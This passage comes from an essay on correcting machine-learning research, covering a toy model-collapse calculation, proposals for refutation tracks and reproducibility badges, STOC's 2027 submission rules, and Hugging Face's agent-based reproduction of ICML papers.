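A toy case shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a "model" is just an estimate of a population's average height. The first model is estimated from the heights of *n* real people. It is then used to generate *n* artificial heights that vary around its estimate, and the next model is estimated from those. Every round adds a new sampling error of the same size, so after *t* models the expected squared error is *t* times the first model's.

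Now suppose that nobody throws any data away, and each model learns from the real people plus everyone invented so far. The newest batch is only 1/*t* of the data, so its sampling error moves the estimate only 1/*t* as far. The expected squared error, as a multiple of the first model's, is

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*t*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many models follow. The last column of the table shows a different compromise, in which each new model learns from *n* people, 10% of them real and measured for the first time and 90% generated by the previous model.

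| Model number | Only the previous model's output | All data kept | 10% new real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 5.3 |

The error levels off in both of the last two columns, but at different values. With 1% new real data instead of 10%, it would level off at about 50. The critics' reassuring result therefore also depends on an assumption about how much real data developers keep using. Their assumption seems much closer to what companies do, since a company with a large collection of human writing has no reason to delete it. Language models are far more complicated than an average height, so the toy case illustrates the logic of the dispute but doesn't predict how fast any real model would degrade.

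A team that reproduced the original experiments would presumably have got the same numbers and reported a success, but readers worried about the future of AI would have learned nothing about whether the experiments resembled that future.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar dispute from neuroscience. A *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS papers reported that artificial networks trained to keep track of their own position naturally developed patterns of activity like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and others argued that the patterns came from the researchers' subtle design choices rather than from the task. Rerunning the code would have produced the same patterns again.

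### How a refutation track would work

The proposal has four criteria for reviewing critiques. A critique should be rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check. It should be substantive, addressing the central claims, methods or assumptions of the original paper. It should be constructive and focus on the research, not the people who did it. It should also be significant, which depends on how influential the original paper is and how much the critique changes what the field believes.

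Requiring submissions to be substantive would exclude papers that only point out wrong attributions or minor mistakes. It might also exclude one of the proposal's own examples, Orabona's complaint that an award-winning method was eight years old, unless the reviewers considered novelty central to the paper. The significance criterion favours critiques of famous papers, which already attract the most critics. Someone who found a serious error in an obscure paper would still have trouble publishing a critique.

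Reviewers would check that the criticized paper's authors knew about the objections and had a proper chance to respond, and the conference would probably invite those authors to take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues don't specify how much influence the invited authors would have. These authors should be able to correct mistakes but not block publication. Reviewers may also have to know who everyone is, because critiques often cite public exchanges such as GitHub issues.

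Finally, the conference would link the original paper to the critique, as journals do with errata. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because the link would reach readers who don't know a critique exists.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections, including that existing tracks are enough because important critiques already get into the main conferences. For example, the re-evaluation of deep reinforcement learning by Agarwal and others won an award. They reply that critiques still have a harder time with indifferent or partisan reviewers. They compare their proposal to the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the conference created because researchers had too little incentive to publish such work and the usual criteria didn't suit it. The comparison is fair, but both successful critiques, the re-evaluation and the min-p paper, dealt with prominent work.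 Neither shows that a small, correct objection can get published, and the significance criterion might keep it out of the new track too.

Another objection is that the track would encourage nit-picking and hostility, especially if groups of critics targeted researchers with highly cited papers. The reply is that the review criteria would keep out petty submissions and those researchers could respond. This should work better than social media, where nobody filters the attacks. But a researcher who faced several critiques at once would still have to spend months answering them, even if reviewers eventually rejected them all.

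The third objection is that refutations can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the attack on an image-classifier defence whose authors had to revise their results. They would require rigorous review of refutations, possibly with several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers.

The 2026 reproducibility track meets only some of this proposal.

| Part of the proposal | NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track |
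|---|---|
| Official place at a major conference | Yes, but in Sydney only and outside the proceedings |
| Independent expert review | Yes, at TMLR |
| Critiques of conclusions as well as numbers | Not explicitly invited, but the min-p critique got in |
| Review criteria designed for critiques | No, only a check that the paper fits the track |
| Formal role for the criticized authors | None in the call for papers |
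| Link from the original paper | None in the call for papers |

### Badges on the original paper

In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) object mainly that separate tracks leave reproductions disconnected from the papers they test. They also object that a conference can accept only a limited number of reproductions. They suggest putting the results on the original paper's page as badges.

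Any independent team could submit a report to the journal or proceedings series that published the paper. If reviewers accepted the evidence, the paper would earn a "Results Reproduced" badge if the team had used the original code, or "Results Replicated" if it had written its own without relying on the original. Asking an AI agent to translate the original code into another language wouldn't count as a replication. Each paper could have at most one badge of each kind, linked to the report. This limit would encourage volunteers to check papers that nobody else has checked, while the significance criterion for refutations would do the opposite.

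Failed replication attempts would also go through review, and the original authors could respond. The journal would link a confirmed failure to the original paper, then correct or retract that paper if necessary. López-Moreno and colleagues would give this job to the proceedings publisher because conference organizers change each year.

The proposal combines two existing systems. ACM, the computing society, has awarded badges through some of its conferences and journals since 2017, but mostly before publication and at the authors' request. The journal IEEE Access gives a badge to papers whose code runs and produces the outputs the authors described. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest starting with a six-month pilot on five to ten papers.

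The model-collapse papers could have earned a "Results Reproduced" badge, which a casual reader might have taken as support for their predictions. Working code also doesn't guarantee correct theory or data, as López-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a common graph-learning benchmark whose wrong values affected six years of research.

Few papers might earn a badge, because a partial reproduction wouldn't be enough. In July 2026 SAI, an organization co-founded by the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to reproduce all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions, and that only eight of them confirmed more than 80% of the paper's claims. Some results didn't match, but other attempts failed because files were missing, instructions were incomplete or models had gone offline. If most papers go without a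 badge for reasons like these, readers can't treat a missing badge as a sign of error.

SAI's reproductions were also expensive, with a median cost of about $8,900 per paper and 17 papers costing more than $100,000 each. This is a serious problem for a more radical idea in the blog post *The illusion of peer review*, which would require researchers to reproduce a paper under review before submitting their own. At SAI's median cost, doing this for the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about $190 million. ICML's chosen papers may cost more to reproduce than ordinary ones, but the post's readers also worried about resources and time. The post suggests that the original authors could supply the computing power, but the total cost would stay the same.

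### Named authors and private videos

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to improve papers before it accepts them. Its organizers worry that AI makes it easy to produce a paper on an important problem without understanding it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out the experimental rules for 2027. Authors may submit at most five papers each and must put their names on them. Submissions are public, partly to discourage unfinished drafts and partly so that reviewers can use AI tools without breaching confidentiality.

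Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but one of them must give the talk. They can't use the video to fix an error or add a missing proof. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

A video can show whether an author understands a proof, which is different from showing that the proof is right. An author who understands the proof is more likely to notice a mistake and can answer questions about the proof later. But the video could disadvantage a nervous speaker with a correct proof, and nobody outside the review process can judge whether that happened, because STOC won't publish the videos.

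The public papers are more useful to outside critics. STOC's submission deadline is 2 November 2026 and decisions will be announced on 1 February 2027, so anyone can spend three months looking for errors before the conference endorses a paper. None of the new policies gives outsiders a formal way to report what they find, so they would have to write to the authors or the committee, or post it online.

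Named submissions can also bias reviewers. In the data-mining conference experiment described earlier, reviewers who could see the names favoured papers by famous authors and top companies. STOC's organizers accept this risk partly because names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions despite its limit of five papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. The organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. If each paper needs three reviews, the 99 committee members and the outside reviewers they recruit will have to produce about 50 reviews per committee member.

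### Checking 2,226 papers in 19 days

Coding agents can check papers much faster than any of these schemes. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, ran a challenge to reproduce papers accepted at ICML. Participants used agents to rerun the experiments and published logbooks of their work. Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for either fully reproducing or fully disproving a claim, so participants had no reason to prefer one outcome. A small-scale reproduction earned one point. An automated judge awarded the points, and the organizers checked the winners.

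In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one disproved or contested claim in 23%, and counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. Serious faults included a flawed theorem about robustness and code that optimized a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. Several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct them.

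But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and human reviewers found that some of the refutations were wrong. Anyone who quotes the 23% as the share of ICML papers with false claims is trusting an automated judge that made mistakes in the participants' favour and, presumably, against them too.

The table compares the schemes. The entries for the refutation track and the badges are predictions, since neither exists yet.

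| Scheme | Speed | Authority | Reach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 track | Months | High, after review at TMLR | TMLR's readers and people in Sydney | 16 studies |
| Refutation track | Months | High, with replies from the original authors | Readers of the original paper, through a link | Mostly influential papers |
| Badges | Months, but teams can start at any time | Fairly high for numbers, low for conclusions | Readers of the original paper | Whatever volunteers choose to check |
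| STOC 2027 rules | Before acceptance | The usual committee review | Anyone can read the papers, but not see the videos | All submissions to one conference |
| Hugging Face challenge | 19 days | Low until a person confirms the result | People who look up the logbooks | 2,226 papers |

The fast scheme and the slow ones could work together. Agents could look for likely faults in thousands of papers, people could confirm the important ones, and a track could publish those with the authors' reply and a link from the original paper. The NeurIPS track already invites studies that use AI to check papers, but it has no procedure for taking confirmed faults from a project like Hugging Face's and attaching them to the papers concerned.

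All of these schemes deal with claims made in research papers, so they miss most company announcements. The NeurIPS track accepts studies of AI systems, but only if they test claims published in leading conferences or journals. Schaeffer and colleagues also designed their track for published research. Neither track would have covered OpenAI's posts about the Erdős problems, Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 or Anthropic's espionage report. If a company announces a score only in a blog post, an outsider who reruns the test and gets a lower score will probably have to publish the result in a blog post too.
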